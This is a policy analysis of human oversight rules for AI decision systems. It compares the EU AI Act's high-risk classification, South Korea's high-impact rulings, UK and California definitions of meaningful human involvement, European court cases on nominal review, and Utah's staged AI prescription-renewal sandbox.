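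Firms can have people review individual AI actions and also hold someone accountable for the process as a whole. For an AI agent that sends payments, a bank could make one senior manager accountable and require a person to approve every large transfer that the bank cannot recall. The manager would have to show the regulator how many of the errors planted to test the approvers they catch, and stop the agent from making those transfers if they catch too few.

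## Writing the rule that says which uses are covered

Once a regulator has decided which AI uses need human oversight, it has to describe them clearly enough for a firm to tell whether its own system is covered. For example, an employer needs to know before it buys hiring software whether it will also have to train and pay reviewers. The Alberta panel wanted regulators to specify the uses, which they can do in at least four ways. These differ mainly in who has to deal with any uncertainty about whether a use is covered.

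| Way of writing scope | Example | Who bears the uncertainty | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of uses | Annex III of the EU's AI Act | People affected by uses that nobody listed | New uses escape, and some harmless ones get caught |
| Set of criteria | Singapore's severity and probability of harm | Firms, which must guess how a regulator would weigh the criteria | Firms judge the same use differently, often in their own favour |
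| General principle | The FSB's call for oversight in proportion to risk | Firms at first, then customers if something goes wrong | The argument about what the principle required starts after the harm |
| Ruling on request | South Korea's confirmation procedure | The firm, until the regulator answers | Answers come late, and firms that expect a bad answer don't ask |

### Specific lists and general principles

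The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that detailed rules cost more to write and general standards cost more to apply, so detail is worth paying for when many people face the same question. Suppose a list of covered uses costs a regulator $3 million more to write than a principle, and each firm pays $2,000 for advice on the list or $15,000 for advice on the principle (the figures are illustrative). The list is then cheaper overall if more than about 230 firms need advice. Thousands of employers use hiring software, so a list would probably be cheaper for that use. If only a dozen companies run stock exchanges in a region, the regulator could publish a principle and talk to each of them.

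Small firms have the most to gain from a short, clear list. Asia Business Daily's *Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?* reported that only 2% of South Korea's AI start-ups had plans for complying with the country's new AI law. At one start-up, the employee responsible for compliance had 420 pages of secondary rules and guidelines to read and could do almost nothing else. Some people worried that developers would assume the strictest category applied to them, to be safe. A large bank can apply what it learns from that reading to many products, which may be one reason the financial industry is comfortable with principles rather than a list.

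A list also helps the people a rule is meant to protect. If "evaluating candidates" is on the list, a rejected applicant can cite it. Under a principle of proportionate oversight, the applicant first has to argue about how much oversight was proportionate, usually without knowing how the software works.

The case for principles is that nobody can list every use in advance. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before most people had heard of AI agents. Firms can also try to avoid a list by relabeling a product, for instance by calling a tool that ranks applicants a "search assistant". A principle covers uses that nobody foresaw, and it gives a firm less reason to relabel its products.

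A regulator can combine the two by listing the uses that are both common and serious and adding a general duty for other uses with comparable effects. It would be fair to enforce the general duty more gently at first, because firms will have had less warning that it applies to them.

### How the EU decides which systems are high-risk

The AI Act relies mainly on lists. Under Article 6, an AI system can become high-risk by two routes. The first covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, under the EU laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and lifts. It applies only if those laws require an outside body to assess the product. The second route covers AI intended for a use in Annex III, which has eight areas:

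- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Annex III covers only specific uses within each area. For example, it lists software that evaluates a person's creditworthiness, but not software that evaluates only companies. It also excludes software used to detect financial fraud, so a bank's fraud model can block a tenant's rent payment without coming under the Act's oversight duties.

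Article 6(3) lets the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) exempt an Annex III system that does not materially influence decisions and meets at least one of four conditions. The examples come from the Act and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade each child is applying for.
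- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for instance by flagging contradictions in a report without changing the conclusion.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's unusual grades, and does not replace or influence the original assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the legal provisions that apply to a benefits claim.

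The Commission wants providers to read these conditions narrowly. A tool that files visa documents into fixed folders could qualify, but one that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" could not, because those labels are value judgements. The UK Home Office defended its visa tool by saying that it only allocated applications. That defence would fail under the EU draft if the tool scored or ranked them.

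No system that profiles people qualifies for an exception. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. This limit matters because much of Annex III concerns evaluating people. A tool that looks for bias in a company's past hiring decisions could be exempt if it used anonymised data, but not if it also evaluated the personal characteristics of individual recruiters.

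The provider decides for itself whether an exception applies. It must document its reasons before putting the system on the market, and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can check the decision later and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The Commission's draft adds no separate test of how much harm the exempt system could do, so meeting one condition is enough even if some risk remains.

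### What follows from classification

Under the design duty in Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

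Except for some biometric identifications, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each result. A provider of hiring software could comply with a human-on-the-loop design if that suited the risks. Article 14 also does not specify what share of errors reviewers must catch. The EU therefore combined a fairly precise list of uses with a general duty, and left much of the detail to technical standards. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, since updated) reports that by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. They have some time left, because the duties for Annex III uses now apply from 2 December 2027.

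### Reformatting job applications and ranking applicants

Two hiring tools show how the tests in Article 6 work. One converts job applications into a standard layout, and the other scores and ranks applicants. The table follows the Commission's draft.

| Test | Reformatting tool | Ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system? | Only if it infers how to produce its output, which a simple conversion script may not do | Yes, if it infers its scores from the applications |
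| Is it part of a regulated product? | No | No |
| Is its purpose in Annex III? | Arguably, because it processes applications during recruitment | Yes, because it evaluates candidates |
| Does it meet a condition in Article 6(3)? | Yes, it performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task | No, its scores influence who gets an interview |
| Does it profile people? | No, it only changes the layout | Yes, so it could not use an exception anyway |
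| Result | Not high-risk, but the provider must document and register the exemption | High-risk, so Article 14 applies |

In one of its examples, the Commission treats a tool that lists the top five candidates as high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because the ranking is still the main input to their decision.

The reformatting tool can lose its exemption if the provider adds features. For example, if an update made it highlight each applicant's most relevant experience, the tool would be assessing which experience is relevant, and a recruiter with 300 applications might read little else. The tool would also lose its exemption if the provider combined it with the ranking tool so that they jointly influenced decisions, because the Commission would treat the two as one system. This prevents providers from dividing a high-risk system into parts that each look harmless. The same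 applies to AI agents that coordinate for a high-risk purpose.

The Commission's draft shows that the categories are easy to confuse. For a tool that organises the information in CVs, the Commission named the exception for narrow procedural tasks but cited the paragraph on preparatory tasks. The tool is exempt either way, but providers have to record which condition they rely on, so the final text should correct the mismatch.

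A harder problem is that the tests depend on what a tool is for, not on how well it works. If the reformatting tool drops a qualification from 2% of 5,000 applications, 100 people may appear to lack a certificate they hold, and some will lose an interview because of it. The tool could still be exempt under Article 6(3), and a recruiter would have no reason to suspect an error. An employer should therefore compare a sample of the reformatted applications with the originals, whether or not the AI Act requires it.

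### Intended purpose and general-purpose assistants

A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, which the provider defines in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. This gives the provider some control over the classification. The European Commission tried to limit that control by considering all these materials together. A provider cannot exclude hiring in its terms of service and then advertise the product with a picture of a recruiter ranking applicants.

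General-purpose assistants are the most difficult case. According to DLA Piper (2026), organisations regularly ask whether tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot are automatically high-risk because people can use them for almost anything. Under the draft, that depends on how the provider presents the tool. If the provider markets the assistant as suitable for all kinds of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses, particularly when they are feasible and foreseeable.

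Most providers will presumably prefer to exclude them. This protects the provider, but it can shift legal duties to a customer who is less able to meet them. If an employer uses such an assistant to rank applicants anyway, it may have changed the intended purpose and taken on the provider's duties under Article 25. A company with 40 employees would then be responsible for the design of a system it cannot change. In practice, it would have to stop using the assistant for hiring or buy a tool built for that purpose. That may be the right outcome, but many small employers will not know that they have become providers.

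### Why adding a person does not change the classification

The Commission's draft does not let firms avoid high-risk status simply by having a person make the final decision. Human involvement does not change what a system is for, so it has no effect on whether the system falls within Annex III. It can matter only as evidence for one of the exceptions, for instance by showing that a tool only prepares material for someone who then does the whole assessment.

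This choice is sensible because firms could otherwise avoid the duty to provide effective oversight just by adding a human reviewer. An employer, for example, could assign someone to click "approve" on every ranking, and Article 14 would no longer require that person to understand the ranking or have any real chance to change it. In the Commission's example of background-check software, a caseworker formally reviews each applicant, but the system is still high-risk because its risk labels heavily influence who goes forward.

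The drawback is that a firm with excellent reviewers must still meet the other duties that come with high-risk status. But an authority can judge a system's purpose from documents before anyone uses it, whereas it would have to measure the quality of review.

### How stakeholders shaped the guidelines

The dispute over exceptions began before the Act passed. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have made every use in Annex III high-risk. When Parliament and the member states moved towards letting providers exempt some systems, more than 100 civil society organisations asked them in 2023 to restore the original approach. They argued that developers should not decide whether the rules applied to them. The legislators kept the exceptions but added the limit on profiling and the duty to register.

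The Act also required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples. The Commission held a first consultation from 6 June to 18 July 2025, according to Mondaq's *Stakeholder input will influence guidelines for AI Act implementation*, and asked respondents for examples and points that needed clarification. The legal deadline for the guidelines was 2 February 2026, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The Commission missed it and published a draft on 19 May.

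A second consultation opened the same day. The Commission planned to close it on 23 June, after five weeks, but extended it to 23 July, according to the compliance software company Secure Privacy. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk confirms the later date in *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* and still presents the text as a draft. The Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

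Businesses mainly wanted to know whether the rules covered their systems. The law firm William Fry, in *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, described the draft as the rigorous guidance industry had been asking for, and noted that it arrived just as the EU was postponing the rules. The draft gives many worked examples, including exempt tools such as software that schedules interviews or checks a lawyer's bar membership. Its narrow reading of the exceptions and its treatment of split systems also partly address the concerns civil society groups had raised about self-assessment.

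It is hard to tell how much the consultation contributed to either. The Commission wrote that it had taken account of the first consultation and of advice from member states, but it did not say which comments influenced which passages of its general principles.

The guidelines will not be binding even when they are final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But national authorities will probably start from them. Secure Privacy advised firms that they would need a well-reasoned file to support a classification that contradicts the guidelines. A company with its own lawyers can afford to write one, but a small company will probably follow the guidelines' examples. Mistakes in those examples could therefore affect many firms that never took part in the consultation.

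### South Korea's rulings on request

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The same day, the Ministry of Science and ICT opened an online service for firms that want to know whether their system counts as "high-impact". The lawyer Lee Keun-woo described the procedure in a column for the news site iNews24 (Jeong, 2026, *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*).

1. The firm reviews the system itself before offering it. This is a legal duty, and the ministry asks firms to request a ruling only if they are still unsure afterwards.
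2. It checks whether the use falls within one of ten areas, which include healthcare, drinking water, and decisions such as hiring and lending that significantly affect people's rights.
3. It assesses how serious the system's effect could be, including how often harm might occur and how far people really intervene.
4. It records its reasons, even if it concludes that the system is not high-impact.
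5. If it still cannot decide, it sends the ministry a description of the product and an outline of the training data.

The ministry normally has 30 days to answer and can extend this once by another 30. A firm whose system is high-impact must manage its risks, be able to explain its results, protect users and provide for human supervision. South Korea therefore combines three of the four ways of writing scope: a list of areas, criteria for seriousness, and a ruling for cases where the first two do not give a clear answer.

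Lee Keun-woo compared a tool that corrects spelling in CVs with one that ranks applicants, and reached the same results as the EU's tests would. But in South Korea, unlike in the EU, real intervention by a person can help keep a system out of the high-impact category. Lee warned that a name in the approval box would not be enough if staff simply copied the ranking, and that a screen with only an "approve" button might count as evidence against the firm. The Korean approach rewards firms that take review seriously, but the ministry must judge the quality of review from documents, and a firm could cut its reviewers' time after getting the answer it wanted.

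#### The first ten months

Firms have continued to ask for clarity, and the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries by September 2026, 212 of them about the duty to tell users about AI, according to Jo (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. Confusion over the criteria for high-impact AI also continued despite the ministry's detailed guidelines. The query counts measure demand for advice, not the quality of the rulings, because the free help desk does not decide whether a system is high-impact.

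Firms also have less reason to seek a ruling for now. According to the US International Trade Administration, the ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm. The duties already apply, but a firm that expects an unwelcome ruling can save money by waiting. The procedure will be better tested when the grace period ends.

One unsettled question is who has to comply. In August, the lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026) wrote in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* that using AI for internal work, such as summarising documents, does not by itself make a company a regulated operator. Yet Lee Keun-woo gave the example of a car parts maker that comes within the hiring area if it uses AI to select applicants. Park (2026) reported in *사내용 AI까지 규제?* that in October the Federation of Korean Industries asked for 19 changes to the law and objected that AI used only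 inside a company faced the same rules as services for customers. Kim (2026) reported in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* that in November another lawyer, Kang Ji-won, was still criticising the law for not making clear who has which duties.

The rule could exempt a company's internal uses of AI if they do not influence decisions about individuals, including its own workers. Summarising the company's meetings, for example, affects hardly anyone outside it. Exempting all internal uses would be a poor solution, because a company that ranks job applicants with in-house software can affect thousands of people who never agreed to its use.

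Civil society groups, by contrast, called the regulation "virtually non-existent" when the ministry consulted on its draft decree in late 2025, partly because they thought the strictest category was too narrow, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Some legislators want to widen it. One bill would add AI that significantly influences job placement, work allocation and personnel management, as Ahn (2026) reported in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. Lee Keun-woo thought the existing wording about hiring and similar decisions might already cover promotion and staff appraisal. The EU list names several of these uses, so a worker there has less need to argue that they are covered.

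#### Making rulings more useful

A regulator that issues rulings needs enough staff to answer on time. If 1,000 firms a year asked for rulings and each took an official three days, the regulator would need about 14 people working on nothing else. It could reduce the number of requests by publishing its answers without the firms' names or trade secrets. One ruling on a tool that summarises CVs could then apply to dozens of similar products, and the regulator would learn from frequent questions which entries on its list needed rewriting.

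Publication would also let others challenge a firm's description of its software. For instance, a union whose members use the software could tell officials that recruiters never look beyond the first ten names. The regulator could also let unions and consumer groups request rulings, since the firms most likely to have misclassified a system are unlikely to ask.

Each ruling should state the facts it depends on and lapse if those facts change. A company with a ruling for its reformatting tool would then have to request a new ruling before adding a feature that highlights the best applicants.

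## Defining what counts as meaningful human involvement

A rule that applies only to decisions software makes alone can exclude many of the uses it lists, even if the list is precise. If hiring is on the list, for example, an employer can have someone click "confirm" next to each of the software's choices and argue that its hiring is exempt. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from an innovation body for London's councils, points out that under UK data protection law, human review both helps determine whether a decision is solely automated and is a duty that firms have to carry out.

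If human involvement exempts an employer from legal duties, even a nominal reviewer is valuable to the employer. Suppose a recruiter costs $36 an hour and 600 people apply for a job. Spending 20 seconds on each application would cost the employer $120, while reading each one properly, at three minutes and 20 seconds, would cost $1,200. If the law counts both as human involvement, the employer can avoid those duties for $120 and has no legal reason to spend the other $1,080.

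The definition of meaningful human involvement can affect a large share of AI uses. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a 2024 Bank of England survey in which 55% of AI applications at UK financial firms involved automated decision-making, but only 2% of those automated uses were fully autonomous. A rule on automated decisions could therefore apply to more than half of the sector's AI or to almost none of it, depending on how the drafters treat uses that are automated but not fully autonomous. Many of these would be too minor to regulate anyway, since firms rated 62% of the automated uses as low in materiality.

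### The UK's rules on automated decisions

The UK GDPR, the country's version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, used to prohibit solely automated decisions with significant effects, apart from a few exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that prohibition with four new articles. Since 5 February 2026, firms have generally been free to make such decisions if they provide safeguards, according to the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The new articles are in the UK GDPR's chapter on the *Rights of the data subject*:

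- Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on someone or a similarly significant one.
- Article 22B keeps tighter limits on significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. Software may make these alone only with the person's explicit consent, or where a contract or the law calls for the decision and there is a substantial public interest.
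- Article 22C requires four safeguards for solely automated significant decisions. The firm must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it, let them obtain human intervention, and let them contest it.
- Article 22D lets a minister specify cases that do or do not count as meaningful human involvement, if both Houses of Parliament approve.

The act does not say what makes involvement meaningful, so firms depend on the regulator for the details. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026), draft guidance from 31 March, sets out five criteria. The person should review the decision when the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence it, have the authority and discretion to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the data behind the decision. The review has to take place before the firm applies the decision, and the firm should keep a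 record of the review.

The draft also says that a reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision, so spot-checks are not enough. An insurer whose staff review only the riskiest claims would still decide the rest by software alone. If those decisions are significant, the insurer owes the claimants the four safeguards. This seems fair, because the insurer can still limit routine review to the cases where it is worth the money, and everyone else can ask for human intervention afterwards.

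The ICO's example of meaningful involvement is an HR manager who issues a warning for lateness after reviewing data from an automated clocking-in system. This is an easy case because the manager can check when someone arrived. The example is less useful for a prediction that an applicant would perform badly, which nobody can check against a record. The ICO considered more detailed guidance that would have graded the stages of automation and specified which ones involve people meaningfully. It expected this to increase confidence, but rejected it as slow and hard for small organisations to implement. Firms therefore have five criteria, but no minimum review time, error rate or level of training.

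The ICO's evidence suggests that firms often misjudge whether their human involvement is meaningful. More than 30 employers voluntarily spoke to the regulator between March 2025 and January 2026 for its report *Recruitment rewired*. Most thought their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence showed that the tools were making solely automated decisions, according to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). *Algorithms in the hiring room*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, suggested that many employers had felt safe because a recruiter reviewed the shortlist at some point. But a recruiter who sees only the shortlist has no part in rejecting the applicants whom the software left off it.

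This finding also casts doubt on official statistics. Only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024, and the ICO inferred in its impact assessment that the true figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement. But firms classified themselves, and the recruitment inquiry found that employers tend to wrongly classify their tools as having human involvement. The figure of 84% for AI adopters who said they check automated outputs may be unreliable for the same reason.

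The ICO has closed its consultation on the draft guidance but has not published a final version, so firms cannot yet tell whether the comments changed the five criteria. It planned to finish the guidance in "Winter 2026", and on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described it as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions will follow, and Rijo (2026) notes in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the ICO must take such a code into account when it enforces the law.

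Article 22D could matter more than either document because it lets a minister define meaningful human involvement by regulation. The minister could close a loophole, for instance by declaring that approving a batch of decisions with one click is never meaningful. Regulations could also declare that spot-checks are enough, which would remove the safeguards from millions of decisions without changing the list of significant ones. Industry and consumer groups have good reason to watch for these regulations as closely as for a new act.

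### How California narrowed its definition

The California Privacy Protection Agency started with a definition that covered much more than decisions made by software alone. Its first draft, in late 2023, applied to technology that makes or carries out a decision or helps a person make one. The formal proposal of November 2024 was slightly narrower, covering technology that "substantially" facilitates human decisions, meaning that its output is a key factor in them. The agency's example was a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor.

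The California Privacy Protection Agency held hearings in January and February 2025 and published a modified text on 9 May, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2025). The new text covered only technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. Substantial replacement means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. After another comment period ended on 2 June, the agency decided that no further substantive changes were necessary. Its board approved the rules 5–0 in July. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

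The final text does specify what a human reviewer must know and do. As Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* and Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* describe, a decision escapes the rules only if it has real human involvement. The reviewer must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
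- review and analyse the output along with any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

#### Who wanted the change

Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, argued that the earlier drafts exceeded the agency's powers and would burden firms that used ordinary software to help their staff. They had a point about breadth, because a careful loan officer who relies heavily on a credit score is still making a decision. Labour groups wanted the rules to keep covering tools that assist managers. A worker can lose a job because a manager follows a software recommendation without much thought, and under the narrower definition the employer may not have to disclose that software was involved.

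IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules* reports heavy lobbying by technology and business groups, civil society and Governor Gavin Newsom. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog objected to the result in *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations*, warning that companies could avoid the rules by having people monitor decisions "in name only". This is partly unfair to the final text, since someone who approves scores without analysing anything would not meet the second condition. But the business itself first judges whether its reviewers meet the conditions. If it decides they do, applicants receive no notice about the technology and may never learn that there was anything to challenge.

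Lawyers quickly noticed the exemption, and the National Law Review told businesses that they could use these technologies and avoid "burdensome compliance activities" if humans were sufficiently involved. This advice is accurate, and some firms will follow it by giving reviewers more time and authority, while others will only rewrite a job description.

#### What happened to the cost estimate

The agency first estimated that the whole package, including new duties on cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, would cost $3.5 billion in the first year. Its staff estimated the first-year cost of the rules on automated decisions at $834 million before the May 2025 changes and $143 million after them. They expected about 90% of the businesses originally covered to fall outside these rules.

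The total cost fell by 83% while the number of businesses covered fell by about 90%, so the average cost per covered business rose by roughly 70%. The savings came mainly from applying the rules to fewer businesses. It is unclear how much the new definition contributed, because the agency also removed behavioural advertising and some other uses from the rules at the same time. The estimates include what businesses save but not what consumers lose when a business no longer has to tell them about an automated decision. A regulator that publishes such figures could also report how many decisions lose protection.

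### European rulings on nominal review

The EU's GDPR still contains the older prohibition. Article 22, as reproduced in EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*, gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing" unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. A firm in the EU therefore has more to gain than a UK firm from showing that a person was involved, and courts have had to decide what involvement is enough.

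In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the case of several drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said that its software only flagged the cases, and that at least two members of a specialist team had to agree before it deactivated anyone. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not, because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the employees had or that their role was much more than symbolic. The ruling left open the possibility that better evidence could show meaningful involvement, but the company had to produce it.

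In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency gave only general information and argued that the bank made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. If only the bank's step had counted, the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have had to give one and the bank did not know how the score was calculated.

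The Amsterdam court examined what the reviewers did, much as the UK and California now do, while the Court of Justice examined how much the output influenced the result. California abandoned a similar test of influence when it dropped the phrase "substantially facilitate". Organizations can less easily avoid such a test by appointing a nominal reviewer, but it can also cover decisions made by a conscientious reviewer who usually agrees with an accurate system.

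*Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in 2026 for making fully automated decisions about drivers and failing to tell drivers about them. The case began with a complaint involving 171 French drivers. Uber is appealing and says that people are involved in these decisions today. Hennis argues that the duty stays with the organisation that decides about the person, regardless of who supplied the software. This is a useful warning for employers who expect their supplier to take full responsibility, but the SCHUFA ruling shows that a company that produces a score can also be responsible.

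### A recruiter with 20 seconds per applicant

Suppose software ranks the 600 applicants in the earlier example. For each one, the recruiter sees a score and a short summary, can open the full application, and clicks "reject" or "interview". The recruiter spends an average of 20 seconds per applicant and invites 30. At a normal reading speed of about 240 words a minute, 20 seconds is enough to read 80 words, or a tenth of an 800-word application.

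None of the three legal tests sets a minimum time, and a minimum would be hard to defend. Twenty seconds may be plenty to confirm that an applicant for a nursing job has no nursing licence. Many recruiters also skim applications when no AI is involved, and those hasty decisions are still human ones. Meaningful involvement depends on whether the recruiter used the time to judge the applicant or just to read the score.

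The average can also hide large differences in how long each applicant's review takes. If the recruiter spends two seconds on each of the 540 lowest-ranked applicants, that leaves about three minutes for each of the other 60. The employer could truthfully report an average of 20 seconds and show excellent notes on everyone it interviewed, even though nobody had considered 90% of the applicants.

| Test | Facts that decide the outcome | Likely result if the recruiter mainly reads the score | What follows |
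|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Whether a trained recruiter considered each person's data and could change the result before the rejection went out | Solely automated | Usually lawful, but the employer must provide the four safeguards |
| California | Whether the recruiter could interpret the score, analysed it with other relevant information, and had authority to change the result | The rules apply | Notice, access to information and, unless an exception applies, a right to opt out |
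| EU | How closely the result follows the ranking, and whether the employer can prove a real assessment | Solely automated | Prohibited unless an exception applies, and then only with safeguards |

Suppose the recruiter opens every application and checks the applicant's last job before deciding. In California, the employer could reasonably argue that the rules don't cover its hiring, provided the recruiter understands the score and also considers the other relevant information. In the UK, the outcome would depend more on how far the ranking relies on profiling and whether glancing at one job is enough for the recruiter to question the ranking. In the EU, the employer could still lose under the reasoning in SCHUFA if almost nobody with a low score got an interview. That ruling concerned an outside agency's score, so a court would first have to extend it to software an employer runs itself.

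An EU employer might instead argue that automated sorting is necessary for entering into a contract. European data protection authorities have accepted that it may be when a popular employer receives tens of thousands of applications. The argument would be weak for 600 applications, which one recruiter could read in about 33 hours. The employer would also have to meet the AI Act's duties for high-risk hiring software, however well its recruiter reviews applications.

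The example suggests that the rule would be better if the regulator attached basic duties, such as telling applicants about the software and letting them contest the result, to any output that is a key factor in a significant decision. Meaningful human involvement would then reduce the remaining duties without removing all of them. The strongest objection is that firms with good reviewers would have to spend somewhat more on notices and appeals. But applicants would know enough to complain when a review was nominal, and firms would gain less from pretending that their reviews were meaningful.

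### Records that would show the involvement was real

An employer that wanted to defend its recruiter would need records from the time of the decisions, because nobody can reliably remember 600 applications. The most useful ones would show:

- what was on the recruiter's screen, which documents the recruiter opened, and for how long
- when the recruiter decided, and when the employer told the applicant
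- a short reason for each decision, including those that followed the ranking
- what training the recruiter had on the software's known errors
- how many applications the recruiter had to process that day, and what happened when the recruiter disagreed with the ranking

The DPO Centre, a data protection consultancy, also advises firms to record reasons when a reviewer accepts a recommendation. Firms can easily forget this, since reviewers normally have to explain only their disagreements. If agreeing takes less work than disagreeing, the software encourages reviewers to agree. Reasons are also easy to fake. A recruiter could paste "insufficient experience" into six hundred entries without considering the applicants, but an inspector can check a specific reason such as "no licence to work as a nurse in this state".

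Agreement rates are as ambiguous as override rates, although Hennis wanted reviewers to reach a different outcome "often enough to prove the route is real". The ICO's older position was more careful. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the ICO's warning that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with the system and could not show they had genuinely assessed its output.

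The employer can test how much the ranking influences the recruiter by hiding it for some applicants. Suppose the recruiter disagrees with the ranking on 12 of 60 random applications when it is hidden, but on only one of another random 60 when it is visible. The recruiter is then probably deferring to the software, even if the logs show that he or she opened every application and wrote a reason for each decision. If the recruiter disagrees on one or two in each group, the high rate of agreement is much less worrying. Reviewing the 60 applications without the ranking would take a little over three hours at a proper reading speed and cost about $120, as much as reviewing all 600 at 20 seconds each.

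## Reducing human review in stages under supervision

If reviewers rarely find a serious error, the firm that pays them will probably ask to review fewer cases. Regulators often can't settle through consultation whether it should. A company may report that its AI system did well on old records, and doctors may reply that real patients forget to mention new symptoms, but neither side can show what would happen until the system handles real cases. A regulator can find out with a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a firm operates under temporarily adapted rules. At first a person still approves every decision and can stop an error before it does harm while the trial produces evidence. If the results are good enough, the regulator lets the firm reduce review in stages.

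### Utah's first medical agreement

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024, partly to run such trials. The office can relax a rule only if the agency that regulates the field also signs the agreement, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The first term can last up to 12 months, and the office can grant two extensions.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy ran its first medical trial with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms. All three parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. A patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or label, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. The software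 checks an electronic database for a newer prescription, then either approves the renewal or refers the patient to a physician. It may not change a dose, start a new drug or renew a controlled substance. The original list had 191 medicines, including antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners.

Utah's Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses the state's doctors, agreed not to treat these renewals as unlawful practice. It also agreed not to discipline a physician just for being the named prescriber on a renewal, if the physician had no direct contact with the patient. The office's FAQ says the licensing standards for responsible clinicians are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with this second commitment. The risk of losing a licence gives physicians a strong reason to check renewals issued in their name, and the commitment weakens that reason.

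In return, Doctronic must report every month how many renewals the AI approved and refused, how often physicians agreed, and what users complained about. It must also report any harm it learns of. Either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason, and the ordinary rules then apply again.

Physician review was to loosen in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician would approve each renewal before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician would review each renewal afterwards. After that, physicians would check 5–10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists what to measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no thresholds, so once the results are in, the two sides will be left to argue about what counts as good enough.

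### What the first five months showed

Doctronic's AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. Counting those second opinions, at least one physician agreed with the AI 97% of the time.

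The 97% figure is generous because the second physician saw only cases where the first had objected, which could raise the AI's score but never lower it. If a second physician had also checked the approvals and objected to 9% of them, both physicians would have agreed with the AI in only about 83% of cases. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent evaluation.

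In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for Utah's medical board, state officials reported that reviewing doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The comparison is sensible because careful doctors do disagree, but both doctors relied on information the AI had gathered. If the AI didn't ask about a recent fall, neither doctor would know to consider one.

The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of these referrals too cautious. The office called this caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

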